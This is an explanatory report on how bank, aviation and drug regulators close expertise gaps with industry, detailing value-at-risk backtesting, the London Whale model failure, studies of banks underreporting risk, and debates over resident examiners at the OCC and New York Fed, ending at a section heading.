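# How overseers in finance, aviation and pharmaceuticals closed expertise gaps with industry, and what carries over to frontier AI

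## What is an expertise gap, and how can an overseer close it?

An expertise gap is the difference between what a company's specialists understand about its product and what the overseer's staff understand. Bank supervisors, aviation authorities and drug regulators judge products that other people built. A bank's mathematicians write the models that estimate its trading losses, an aircraft maker's engineers design the flight controls, and a drug company's scientists run the trials of its medicine.

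Some gap is normal, since an inspector can check an airliner without being able to build one. The gap becomes dangerous when the overseer's staff can no longer tell a sound answer from a confident one, because the firm is then in effect checking its own work. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* formally models a case close to this extreme, in which only the firm knows what each policy would do and the agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. Overseers in all three industries have spent decades trying to escape this dependence on the companies they check, or at least to make it safer.

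### The overseers

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which Congress created in 1863, charters and supervises national banks. Its budget summary for fiscal 2027 lists 961 national banks and federal savings associations under its supervision, and about $16.7 trillion in assets across all the institutions it oversees. The Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks and the state-chartered banks that have joined its system. Its Board of Governors is legally responsible for this supervision but leaves much of the daily work to 12 regional Reserve Banks, according to *Large Bank Supervision* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

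In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks. In the euro area, the European Central Bank has directly supervised the largest banks since 2014, using teams that combine its own staff with staff from the national authorities.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States before airlines may fly them, and continues to oversee manufacturers and airlines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine may be sold in the United States. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the European Union, and the European Commission grants authorisation based on the EMA's opinion.

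Bank supervisors follow the same firm year after year, while the FAA, the FDA and the EMA do much of their hardest work when a single product comes up for approval. A remedy for an expertise gap that suits ongoing supervision may not suit product approval, and vice versa.

### Skill, information and time

People who complain that a regulator "does not understand" its industry often treat three different shortages as one. The staff may lack the skill to interpret what they see. They may lack access to facts that the firm holds, which is an information gap. Or they may have the skill and the facts but too little time to apply one to the other.

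International banking standards distinguish between a supervisor's access to banks, the number of its staff and their skills. The standards are set by the Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors from many countries, and serve as the de facto minimum worldwide, according to BIS's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024). Principle 1 of the detailed text, the Basel Committee's *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024), requires that a supervisor have full access to a bank's board, management, staff and records. Principle 2 calls for a budget that provides enough staff, with skills to match the risks of the banks. A supervisor could meet any one of these three requirements without meeting the other two.

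In finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities firms, let the major investment banks calculate their capital with their own models in exchange for new oversight powers. Those powers "went essentially unused", according to *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014). The right to inspect a bank is useful only if the overseer has staff who can understand what they find, and if those staff carry out inspections.

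The FAA had the opposite problem with the Boeing 737 MAX. It employed engineers who could have judged the aircraft's flight-control software, but some of them did not know that Boeing had given part of that software more power over the aircraft during development. Hiring more engineers would not have helped unless someone had shown them the change. The FDA of the 1980s had physicians and statisticians on its staff and received extensive trial data from companies. But it had too few reviewers for the number of files, so applications commonly waited two years or more for a decision, a delay that more access to company data would not have shortened.

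The shortages also interact. An overseer that gets much more data needs more hours and more skill to read it, so closing the information gap can make the other two worse.

### Six remedies

Overseers in the three industries have relied mainly on six ways of closing the gap.

| Remedy | How it works | Shortage it eases first |
|---|---|---|
| Special pay | A legal power lets the authority pay certain specialists above the ordinary government scale, so that it can hire them and keep them. | Skill |
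| Secondment | A specialist works at the authority for a limited time while staying on the payroll of a firm or another organisation. | Skill |
| Resident examiners | Supervisors have their regular workplace inside the bank and follow its business throughout the year. | Information |
| In-house laboratories | The authority's own scientists test products and develop test methods, so that it has results the firm did not supply. | Information and skill |
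| Pooled national experts | Authorities in several countries contribute specialists to shared assessments, so that no country needs a full set of its own. | Skill and time |
| Delegation | The authority hands some of its checks to private people or firms, who act on its behalf. | Time |

The remedies differ most in where the knowledge ends up. Special pay and laboratories bring it into the authority. A secondment lends it, and when the specialist leaves, the authority keeps only what colleagues have learned. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief on how regulators acquire technical knowledge, von Knebel warns that borrowed expertise can deepen an agency's dependence over time if the agency doesn't also build its own capacity. Delegation leaves much of the knowledge in the firm. It saves the authority time, but the authority needs enough skill to review the firm's checks, and it may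 lose that skill if its own staff stop doing the work.

*Risk-Focused Bank Examinations* describes resident examination, in which OCC examiners stay at a large bank all year, monitor it continuously, and report to a deputy comptroller in Washington. They see far more than a visiting team would, but whether they understand more depends on their expertise.

### Capture and the revolving door

Secondment, resident examination and delegation all bring an overseer's staff closer to the firms it oversees. The persistent worry about this closeness is regulatory capture, in which money, careers, shared outlook or dependence on industry information steer the overseer's decisions toward the industry's interests.

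Scholars disagree about how much it takes to establish capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the word for cases in which the industry itself, by intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore give an account of the public interest that others could refute, show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry, and show that deliberate industry action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Neither a lenient ruling nor an official's move to a job with a regulated company proves any of this. Carpenter and Moss compare such evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder, which is a reason to investigate the son but not a ground to convict him.

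GAO uses a looser definition that also counts decisions that drift toward private interests without pressure from industry. The looser definition seems better for designing safeguards, which are meant to catch risks early, but the strict one is fairer for judging what an agency did.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, and weak when it reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If they are right, evidence of industry influence over a remedy is a reason to try repairing the remedy before abandoning it.

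Material capture works through self-interest, such as a stake in campaign money, agency budgets or careers. The revolving door, the movement of staff between an overseer and the firms it oversees, is partly a form of material capture. GAO reports that experts worry that examiners who hope for a better-paid job at a bank may be less willing to challenge it, and that banks that hire former examiners gain staff who can guide them through the rules.

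Cultural capture can occur without self-interest. Kwak traces it to identity, status and relationships, because officials more readily adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. The psychological evidence for the effect of identity is fairly solid. In one experiment that Kwak cites, officers in a Swiss military training programme trusted members of their own platoon more than outsiders, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. The effect is harder to test in regulators, and Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. In *Cultural capture among regulators*, Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025) have tried to make the idea more measurable. They derived 33 behavioural indicators from a systematic review of 39 works and grouped them under closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities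 and networks.

An expertise gap makes information capture possible. Wagner argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure* that parties can dominate an agency's decisions through the sheer volume of what they submit, because US law does little to make them filter it and gives them reasons to send too much. A firm can also submit only the information that favours it. Both tactics work only on an overseer that cannot sort and test the material itself. Expertise therefore helps protect an overseer's independence from this form of capture, even though the two are usually seen as a trade-off.

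Keeping a distance from industry also has drawbacks. Reiss (2014) points out that a close relationship with industry can give an agency better information, raise compliance and prevent unintended consequences, and that an adversarial relationship can end very badly. An overseer that excluded all industry specialists would avoid the revolving door but might not understand the product.

### Five tests

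A remedy can look good by one test and poor by another, so it helps to apply the same five tests to each remedy.

The first consideration is depth of knowledge, meaning whether the staff can rework a firm's analysis or only ask questions about it. There are few good measures of this. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) used the share of an agency's employees who hold a doctorate or higher qualification. The Federal Reserve ranked in the 99th percentile of US federal agencies and the SEC in the 73rd, while the OCC, the FAA and the FDA had no score of their own. The measure is crude because a count of doctorates does not distinguish a monetary economist from an examiner who can analyse a trading model in detail.

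Expertise also goes out of date. A specialist hired from industry arrives knowing the current methods but starts to fall behind immediately. The Basel Committee expects supervisors to assess their staff's skills every year, compare them with what they will need over the short and medium term, and act on any shortfall.

Capture can make an overseer fail the test of independence. One common safeguard is to rotate staff. In a review of US bank supervision, GAO reasoned that rotating the officials who handle large banks at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, could limit close relationships with bank managers. Funding can also threaten independence. Banks pay about 94 percent of the OCC's costs through regular assessments, and some of the experts GAO consulted think that fee-funded regulators may feel pressure to favour the firms that pay. According to Kwak, the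 Office of Thrift Supervision, a since-abolished regulator of savings institutions, seemed to court fee-paying institutions with the promise of lax rules.

How widely an overseer can use a remedy depends on what it costs at scale. The OCC spent about $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025, only $7.14 for every $100,000 of assets it regulated. Its 3,482 full-time posts, including lawyers and administrators, came to fewer than four for each of its 961 banks and savings associations. An agency of that size could not keep a resident team in every bank. The Federal Reserve had dedicated teams for just 13 of the largest financial firms when GAO reviewed its programme in 2017.

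The last test is whether a remedy survives budget cuts and changes of government. Recent events in US bank supervision show how quickly staff numbers can fall. The OCC estimates 2,767 full-time posts for fiscal 2026, about a fifth fewer than a year earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, planned to shrink the Board's supervision division from nearly 500 authorised posts to roughly 350 by the end of 2026. She had completed a reorganisation of the unit by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026). A wider restructuring followed in October, which will group supervision into five regions and raise the size at which banks face tougher standards (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul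 of its bank supervision*). Both agencies set out to shrink even though they raise their own money and don't depend on annual appropriations from Congress.

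## How did bank supervisors learn to check the models of quantitative trading desks?

A trading desk at a large bank can hold thousands of positions whose values move with interest rates, share prices and currencies, and partly with one another. In the early 1990s banks began to summarize the risk of such a portfolio in one number, value at risk (VaR). VaR estimates the loss that the portfolio has only a small, specified probability of exceeding over a given period. A desk whose one-day VaR is $10 million at the 99 percent level should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred.

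One common way to calculate VaR is to work out what today's positions would have gained or lost on each of the past 500 trading days. The 99 percent VaR is then roughly the fifth-largest loss. Another way is to assume that gains and losses follow a normal distribution, which puts the 99 percent VaR at a loss of 2.33 standard deviations. Either way, the result depends on how far back the data go, how the model prices options and which markets it treats as moving together. The bank's specialists make those choices, and a supervisor who sees only the final number cannot tell whether they chose well. VaR also does not measure how far losses could exceed it on the worst 1 percent of days.

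### The bargain of 1996

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer any. In April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard formula for the capital that banks should hold against trading losses. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and the committee agreed, on conditions that the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) sets out. A bank had to calculate VaR every day at the 99 percent level, for a price shock equivalent to ten trading days, using at least a year of market data. Its capital charge was then the higher of two amounts:

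- the previous day's VaR
- three times the average daily VaR of the preceding 60 business days

Suppose a bank's one-day VaR stays at $10 million. The rules let banks convert this to a ten-day VaR, usually by multiplying it by the square root of ten, which gives $31.6 million. Tripling that gives about $95 million of capital.

Many banks objected to the factor of three, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no factor. The committee replied that large price moves happen more often than the normal distribution implies, that the past can be a poor guide to the future, and that models simplify complex instruments such as options. In effect, the factor made banks hold extra capital to cover what supervisors could not verify about their models.

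American regulators went further than the committee. Their final rule, *Risk-Based Capital Standards* in the Federal Register (1996), dropped the standard method for general market risk and required every bank with significant trading exposure to use its own model. Most commenters on the proposal had said that models measured the risk more accurately. They also had money at stake, because the models generally produced a lower capital charge. The Basel Committee (1996) reported this in December of that year, after trying both methods on the actual portfolios of several major banks, and welcomed it as a reward for building good models.

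The approach appealed to supervisors because they could judge a model by counting the days on which losses exceeded its predictions, without needing to understand the model itself.

### How much a backtest can detect

This counting is called backtesting, and the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) made it a rule. Every quarter, the bank compares its one-day VaR with its trading result for each of the last 250 trading days. A day on which the loss exceeds VaR is an exception. A correct 99 percent model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average, and the actual number determines the multiplier. The zones are still in use, though the multipliers have changed.

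| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier in the present Basel rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow (now amber) | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

In the example above, ten exceptions would raise the capital charge from about $95 million to about $126 million.

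A count this small depends heavily on chance. If the days are independent, the number of exceptions follows the binomial distribution, so a model whose true exception rate is *p* produces exactly *k* exceptions over 250 days with probability C(250, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*). Adding up these probabilities gives the test's error rates. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* still includes these rates.

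| Days the model truly covers | Exceptions expected | Chance of green | Chance of yellow | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |

The test flags a correct model about one year in nine. A model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should still passes 44 percent of the time, and one that produces three times as many passes 13 percent of the time. In that last case, VaR covers only 97 percent of days, which under the normal distribution means it is about a fifth too low.

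More data helps supervisors catch a flawed model, but collecting it takes years. Over three separate years, a model with 98 percent coverage would have only about an 8 percent chance of staying green every year, but a correct model would have a 29 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The committee knew that no single cut-off could keep both kinds of error low, so it created a middle zone.

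It also put the burden of proof in that zone on the bank. The multiplier goes up unless the bank can show that its model is fundamentally sound, for example by documenting each exception and backtesting separate parts of its portfolio. This is a sensible approach for a less expert supervisor, because the firm has to do the explaining. Someone at the authority must still judge the explanation. The committee's list of possible causes ranges from calculation errors, such as dividing by the wrong number, to bad luck, and the bank will usually prefer to blame bad luck.

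The capital penalty deters understatement less than it may seem to. Suppose again that trading results follow the normal distribution and that supervisors apply every increase in the table. Under the 1996 rules, a model with 97 percent coverage then has an average multiplier of about 3.63, against 3.05 for a correct model. But its VaR is 19 percent too low, so the bank holds about 4 percent less capital than it should. Larger understatements reduce capital further, because the multiplier stops at 4. A bank that reported half its true VaR would be in the red zone almost every year and would still hold about a third less capital than an honest bank in the green zone. Supervisors can stop this only by investigating the model and forbidding its use, which takes staff who can recognise a bad model.

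### What the present rules changed

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 showed that VaR does not measure how large extreme losses can be, so the current Basel standard bases capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the days beyond a cut-off. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in its chapter on calculating capital, sets the cut-off at the 97.5th percentile and requires banks to calibrate the measure to the worst 12 months for their portfolio in a period going back to at least 2007. The lower multipliers in the table apply to this stricter measure, although banks still use VaR for backtesting.

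Supervisors also now test each trading desk separately, under the backtesting chapter of the *Internal models approach*. A desk loses permission to use the bank's model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99 percent level, or more than 30 at the 97.5 percent level. The first limit is loose, since by the committee's probabilities a model that actually covers only 95 percent of days would stay within it about half the time.

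A second desk-level test compares the daily profits and losses from the detailed pricing systems that traders usually use with those from the risk model's simpler ones, for the same positions over 250 days. If the rank correlation between the two sets of results falls below 0.70, or if their distributions differ too much, the desk has to use the standard method. Even in a calm year, the test can reveal that a model omits an important risk, which a count of exceptions can miss if the omission has not yet caused an unexpected loss.

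Some models cannot be backtested. Banks must estimate losses from defaults in their trading book at the 99.9 percent level over a year, so losses would exceed a correct model's estimate only about once in a thousand years. The committee accepts that such models cannot be validated directly. It tells supervisors and firms to rely on stress tests and similar methods, and to choose the exact procedures together. Supervisors' own understanding matters most for these models, because actual losses will not show in time whether the estimates are right.

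Banks have responded to the tougher conditions by giving up some of their models. Bank of Montreal and UBS chose the standard method (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Regulators in several places are now softening the rules, but risk managers expect model use to increase only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). Timetables have also slipped. The European Commission has delayed the package, and it reports that Britain expects to apply the new standard method from 2027 and the new rules for models from 2028. American regulators proposed in March 2026 to replace VaR with expected shortfall and to abolish the separate approaches that let the largest banks use internal models for other risks, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

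A standard formula requires less expertise from supervisors but measures risk more crudely. Banks will keep using their own models to run their trading desks, so supervisors still have to examine those models if they want to know whether a bank understands its risks.

### The OCC's quantitative economists

The OCC has tried to build this skill inside the agency. At the end of 2007 it employed 31 quantitative economists, supported by six research associates and analysts. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, required the OCC and the Federal Reserve to evaluate the quantitative models that banks build and use. A few years later, the OCC had 53 quantitative economists and seven support staff, according to *Banking Regulators Hire Math Geeks*, a Reuters article on Fox Business.

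Members of the team work with examiners rather than replace them. An examiner who has to assess a bank's market-risk or credit-risk model can draw on economists who specialise in such models, and who also do research, most of which the OCC says they publish in peer-reviewed journals. After the crisis the team went beyond questioning the banks' work and began to build models of its own, so that it could check a bank's results against an independent estimate. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised it without pay on tools to find credit risk, starting with mortgages. Recruitment was harder, as the OCC offered $80,000 to $175,000 a year for people who could earn upwards of $500,000 on Wall Street. (Congress has given bank regulators special powers over pay, but these have limits.)

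An executive at one of the largest banks complained to Reuters about a dispute with OCC staff over a model for valuing a type of bond. The dispute took weeks to resolve, although the two models gave almost the same answer and the Federal Reserve had already vetted the bank's version. The bank ended up running both models to satisfy the OCC. A Treasury official said that the OCC's specialists often had less experience than the banks' own, and that bankers privately ridiculed them for second-guessing models they did not fully understand.

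Both critics were anonymous and one had an obvious interest, so their complaints are weak evidence about the quality of the team as a whole. The bond dispute can count in the team's favour, since its economists had built a model that closely matched the bank's. But the complaint about time is harder to dismiss. An agency with about 50 specialists and hundreds of banks does not have the staff to spend weeks on a difference that hardly changes the result, and judging which differences matter takes experience.

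### Making banks check their own models

A big bank may use thousands of models, more than even a much larger team of supervisors could have examined. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC therefore issued joint guidance, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7, that left most of the checking to the banks.

The guidance called for models to be validated by people who had not built them and had no stake in their approval. These validators were to examine the theory and data behind each model, monitor whether it still suited the bank's business, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. Supervisors would then check the validation by reading the validators' reports and asking how the bank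 had dealt with their findings.

This delegation lets a small authority cover far more than it could alone. It also gives the supervisor an expert ally inside the bank whose job is to doubt the model. But validators work for the bank, often under pressure to approve a model that the business wants. A supervisor who reads only the paperwork may not notice when they have given in.

### The London Whale

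A trading loss at JPMorgan tested the new arrangement within a year. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, had built up a position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The position was so large that other traders nicknamed the London trader who ran it "the London Whale". The position lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

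In January of that year the office exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. The bank temporarily raised the limit and, at the end of the month, switched the office to a new VaR model. Reported VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, according to the 2013 report of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. This allowed the traders to keep adding to the position.

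JPMorgan's task force later reported that the model's developer had never built a VaR model before. The bank's reviewers approved it after limited testing, although it ran on a chain of spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved the result and made markets look less volatile than they were. In 1996 the Basel Committee had used almost the same kind of mistake as an example of a failure in a model's basic integrity. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May 2012, which raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

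The Senate investigators found that the bank's routine reports to the OCC had shown both that it had breached the limit and that a new model would sharply lower VaR, but the OCC had not questioned the change before the trades made the news. The OCC had resident examiners at the bank and dozens of employees who could have found the flaw, but no one connected the breach with the new model and sent a specialist to look. A backtest would have taken time to reveal the flaw, because exceptions need time to accumulate. A simple rule might have helped more, such as requiring a specialist to review any model change that greatly lowers a risk measure before the bank may use it.

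### Do banks shade their models?

The London Whale model contained an honest mistake, and such mistakes could in principle make risk estimates too high or too low. The more serious question for supervisors is whether banks favour low estimates when these reduce the capital they must hold.

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002), in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, compared the VaR estimates of six large US banks with their daily trading results and found the estimates mostly too cautious. But the losses that did exceed VaR tended to be large and close together. This clustering contradicts the assumption, behind the Basel error rates, that such losses occur independently from one day to the next.

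*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that a fall in a bank's equity was followed by substantially more VaR exceptions in the next quarter, especially at banks with large trading operations and in periods of stress across the financial system. Turbulent markets could explain part of this pattern, since they both reduce equity and cause exceptions. The study therefore also used a break in the Basel penalty schedule, which changes how much a bank gains from underreporting but does not change market conditions. The results again suggested that banks underreport risk to lower their capital requirements. If so, VaR is least reliable when banks are short of capital, which is when supervisors most need it.

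Studies of credit models can make a cleaner comparison, because they follow individual loans. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German banks as they moved their loans in stages from standard capital rules to their own models. Loans under the models had default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks predicted. Yet the banks charged higher interest on these same loans. This is hard to reconcile with honest error, because it suggests that their loan officers knew about the risk the models left out.

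*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared risk estimates from US banks that had lent to the same borrower through the same syndicated loan. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, and the effect was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. Because the borrower was the same, the differences must come from the banks. Supervisors could make similar comparisons with little effort, using several banks' estimates for the same loan or test portfolio, without first deciding which model is right.

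In the three more recent studies, bias was greater when a bank had more to gain from it, so a supervisor with few specialists could reasonably send them first to banks whose capital is running low. The evidence does not show that every bank biases its estimates, and the credit studies do not necessarily apply to trading desks, because a desk learns every day whether its losses exceeded its VaR, while a loan may take years to default.

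The European Central Bank (ECB) took the most expensive approach and inspected the models on site. Between 2017 and 2019, its targeted review of internal models (TRIM) carried out 200 investigations at 65 large banks, covering credit, market and counterparty risk. The teams, made up of staff from the ECB and national authorities with help from outside consultants, found more than 5,000 shortcomings. In its final report in 2021, the ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models once they had made the necessary corrections. It estimated that the review added about €275 billion to risk-weighted assets, the measure of exposure on which capital requirements are based, or about 12 percent of the amount covered by the inspected models.

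Some of that increase came from differences in how countries had applied the rules, so it doesn't measure how far banks had deliberately shaded their numbers. It does show that routine supervision had left large errors in place for years, mostly in the banks' favour, and that a supervisor with enough skilled people could find them. Few authorities could assemble that many skilled people on their own.

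### Retreat since 2025

American regulators have since moved in the other direction. On April 17, 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps effective challenge and the main elements of validation. But it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" but covers other kinds of AI model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, and it withdraws the OCC's handbook for examiners on model risk management.

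The agencies justify the change by citing 15 years of experience and the need to match effort to risk. This is reasonable for small banks with simple models, which gain little from elaborate validation. The loss is more serious at large trading banks, where SR 11-7 let a small team of supervisors rely on the banks' own validators. Those validators now have less outside support when the business side wants them to approve a doubtful model.

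The specialists who would check the validators are also leaving. The OCC's Economics and Risk Analysis Division, which employs most of the agency's modelling experts, faced heavy staff cuts, according to six people cited in *Brain drain at OCC raises concerns about US model supervision*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. The article raises the possibility that the reduced capacity to validate bank models is intentional. A move to standard capital formulas would partly justify the reduction, since the agency would have fewer models to approve.

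Schroeder, Biswas and Christy reported for Reuters that Bowman is cutting the Federal Reserve Board's supervision division by 30 percent through attrition, retirements and voluntary departures. In a memo to staff, she described an organisation with fewer layers of management, according to Banking Dive. At a staff meeting, she urged the division to concentrate on material risks and rely more on the work of a bank's primary regulator. The Fed's new supervisory principles tell examiners not to give "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation". The banking industry welcomed the principles, as Rugaber and Sweet (2025) reported in *Fed wins banking industry praise for new guidelines on supervision*.

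Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, answered that the cuts would slow supervisors down, limit their findings and make it harder to act before excessive risk builds up. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the Federal Reserve of repeating its approach from before the 2008 crisis. Bowman's priority is reasonable up to a point, because the bond-model dispute shows how much time specialists can waste on immaterial differences. But relying on the primary regulator, the OCC in the case of national banks, works only if that regulator keeps its own experts. A flawed VaR model can also look like a matter of procedure and documentation until the bank loses money, as it did at JPMorgan. The OCC took several years after 2007 to add 22 quantitative economists, so an agency that lets such people go cannot expect to replace them quickly when markets fall.

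## Does stationing examiners inside a bank sharpen supervision or blunt it?

The OCC's resident examiners at JPMorgan did not question the London Whale model in time. Critics of resident examination think this happened because people who spend years inside one bank come to trust it. Defenders reply that nobody can understand a bank with trillions of dollars in assets by visiting it once a year. The evidence on both sides is thin, partly because nearly everything an examiner finds is secret.

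### How resident examination works

The OCC keeps a "continuous, on-site presence" at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets and at those with a foreign parent, according to its *Large and Global Financial Institutions*. Each large bank has its own full-time examiner-in-charge, who directs a team. In the years after the financial crisis, the OCC had as many as 60 people at a single bank. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), which supervises the parent companies of the big Wall Street banks, had 15 to 40 for each of the largest. These staffing figures come from a Wall Street Journal article reproduced in part by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation.

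The examiners have their own offices in the bank's building and little casual contact with the bankers. Keith Noreika, a former bank lawyer who ran the OCC for several months in 2017, called these offices "entirely sacred space" and said that bankers could not even have lunch with the examiners, according to American Banker's *New OCC head scraps plan to move big bank examiners off site*. The examiners still have unrestricted, real-time access to the bank's management information systems and can question executives face to face (OCC, 2014).

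Examiners' main tool is the "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a confidential instruction to fix a problem. A bank that does not comply risks formal enforcement action. Examiners also rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating can restrict what the bank may do.

Regulators have recently narrowed these powers. Examiners may now issue an MRA only for a material financial risk, according to *Factbox-How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision*, a Reuters article published by the Miami Herald in May 2026. For anything less, or for a problem the bank found itself and has begun to fix, they can make only a nonbinding "observation". The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) included the focus on material financial risks in final standards in August, as Sanneh (2026)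 reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. The change reduces the benefit of having examiners in the building every day. They are well placed to notice a weak control before it causes a loss, but at that stage the weakness may not count as a material financial risk.

A bank may not publish its rating or its MRAs without the agency's consent. Secrecy makes it easier for bankers to be frank and stops a bad rating from starting a depositor run. But it also prevents the public from distinguishing a bank with no problems from one whose examiners have failed to press it about its problems. *What Do Supervisors Do* (2017), a New York Fed account of its own methods, acknowledges that confidentiality is one reason supervision can be opaque to outsiders.

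### Deference at the New York Fed

David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University who had been a banker at Bankers Trust in the 1980s, was an early advocate of monitoring banks all year round and later wrote the best-known criticism of how it worked. In 1997 the New York Fed hired him to study its examinations. He advised it to spend more time understanding the banks' businesses and to replace the single year-end examination with continuous monitoring, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). In testimony to the Senate, Beim (2014) said that examiners should start from a bank's strategy for making money and ask what risks it was likely to bring. This is a good argument for stationing examiners inside banks, because such knowledge builds up over years and an examiner who has it can judge which of a bank's thousands of models deserve a specialist's time.

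In 2009 William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked Beim to return and investigate what supervisors should learn from the financial crisis. Eight senior staff helped him. They expected the report to stay internal, so they had little reason to soften it.

Examiners inside the banks relied on good relationships with bankers to do their work, and many believed a non-confrontational style helped. The review found "excessive deference" and a reluctance to press banks for changes. Some interviewees blamed a lack of seniority and training, according to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014). Examiners also said it was demoralising when a bank complained about them and senior management did not back them.

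Much of the trouble lay at the New York Fed's own headquarters. Managers decided by consensus, and layers of vetting watered down examiners' findings, according to the journalist Jake Bernstein's summary of the report, quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Lessons for Nonprofits in Organizational Culture at the NY Fed*. Beim later said that employees who spoke out were "frequently hammered down", according to Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's 'intensely deferential' regulatory culture*.

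The review is valuable because insiders criticised their own institution. But they were looking back on a disaster, and the review did not compare resident examiners with similar examiners who worked elsewhere, so it cannot show that residence caused the deference. If managers weakened findings after examiners had made them, moving the examiners to headquarters would not have solved the problem and would have put them closer to the managers responsible.

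### The Segarra recordings

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in late 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs and lost her job after seven months. She said the Fed dismissed her for refusing to withdraw a negative finding about how Goldman handled conflicts of interest. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published extracts in September 2014.

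In one recording, Fed staff discuss a meeting with Goldman about a deal that had troubled them. One employee worries that criticism might discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future. Deference can arise this way without corruption or even friendship. Resident examiners depend on the bank's cooperation every day and may hold back to preserve it. A visiting team has less to lose by causing offence, but it also learns less about the bank.

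The New York Fed replied that it had dismissed Segarra purely for her performance. It also rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision, according to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014). A federal court dismissed her lawsuit because the whistleblower law she relied on did not cover breaches of supervisory guidance, so the court never decided whether her finding was right.

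The opening statement at a Senate hearing that November (*Senate Hearing 113-570*) referred to reports from former employees that suggested a return to "business as usual" at the New York Fed. Dudley defended his staff's motives. When Senator Elizabeth Warren compared a supervisor to a police officer on the beat, he preferred to compare one to a fire warden, who makes sure that a building is run safely. The comparisons imply different ideas of a good examiner, because a fire warden can work amicably with a building's owner in a way that a police officer cannot.

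The recordings are weaker evidence than the Beim review because they cover one team at one bank, and Segarra, who made them, was in a dispute with her employer. She was a resident examiner herself, so her case also shows that an examiner can work inside a bank and remain critical of it, at least for seven months.

### The OCC asks foreign supervisors for advice

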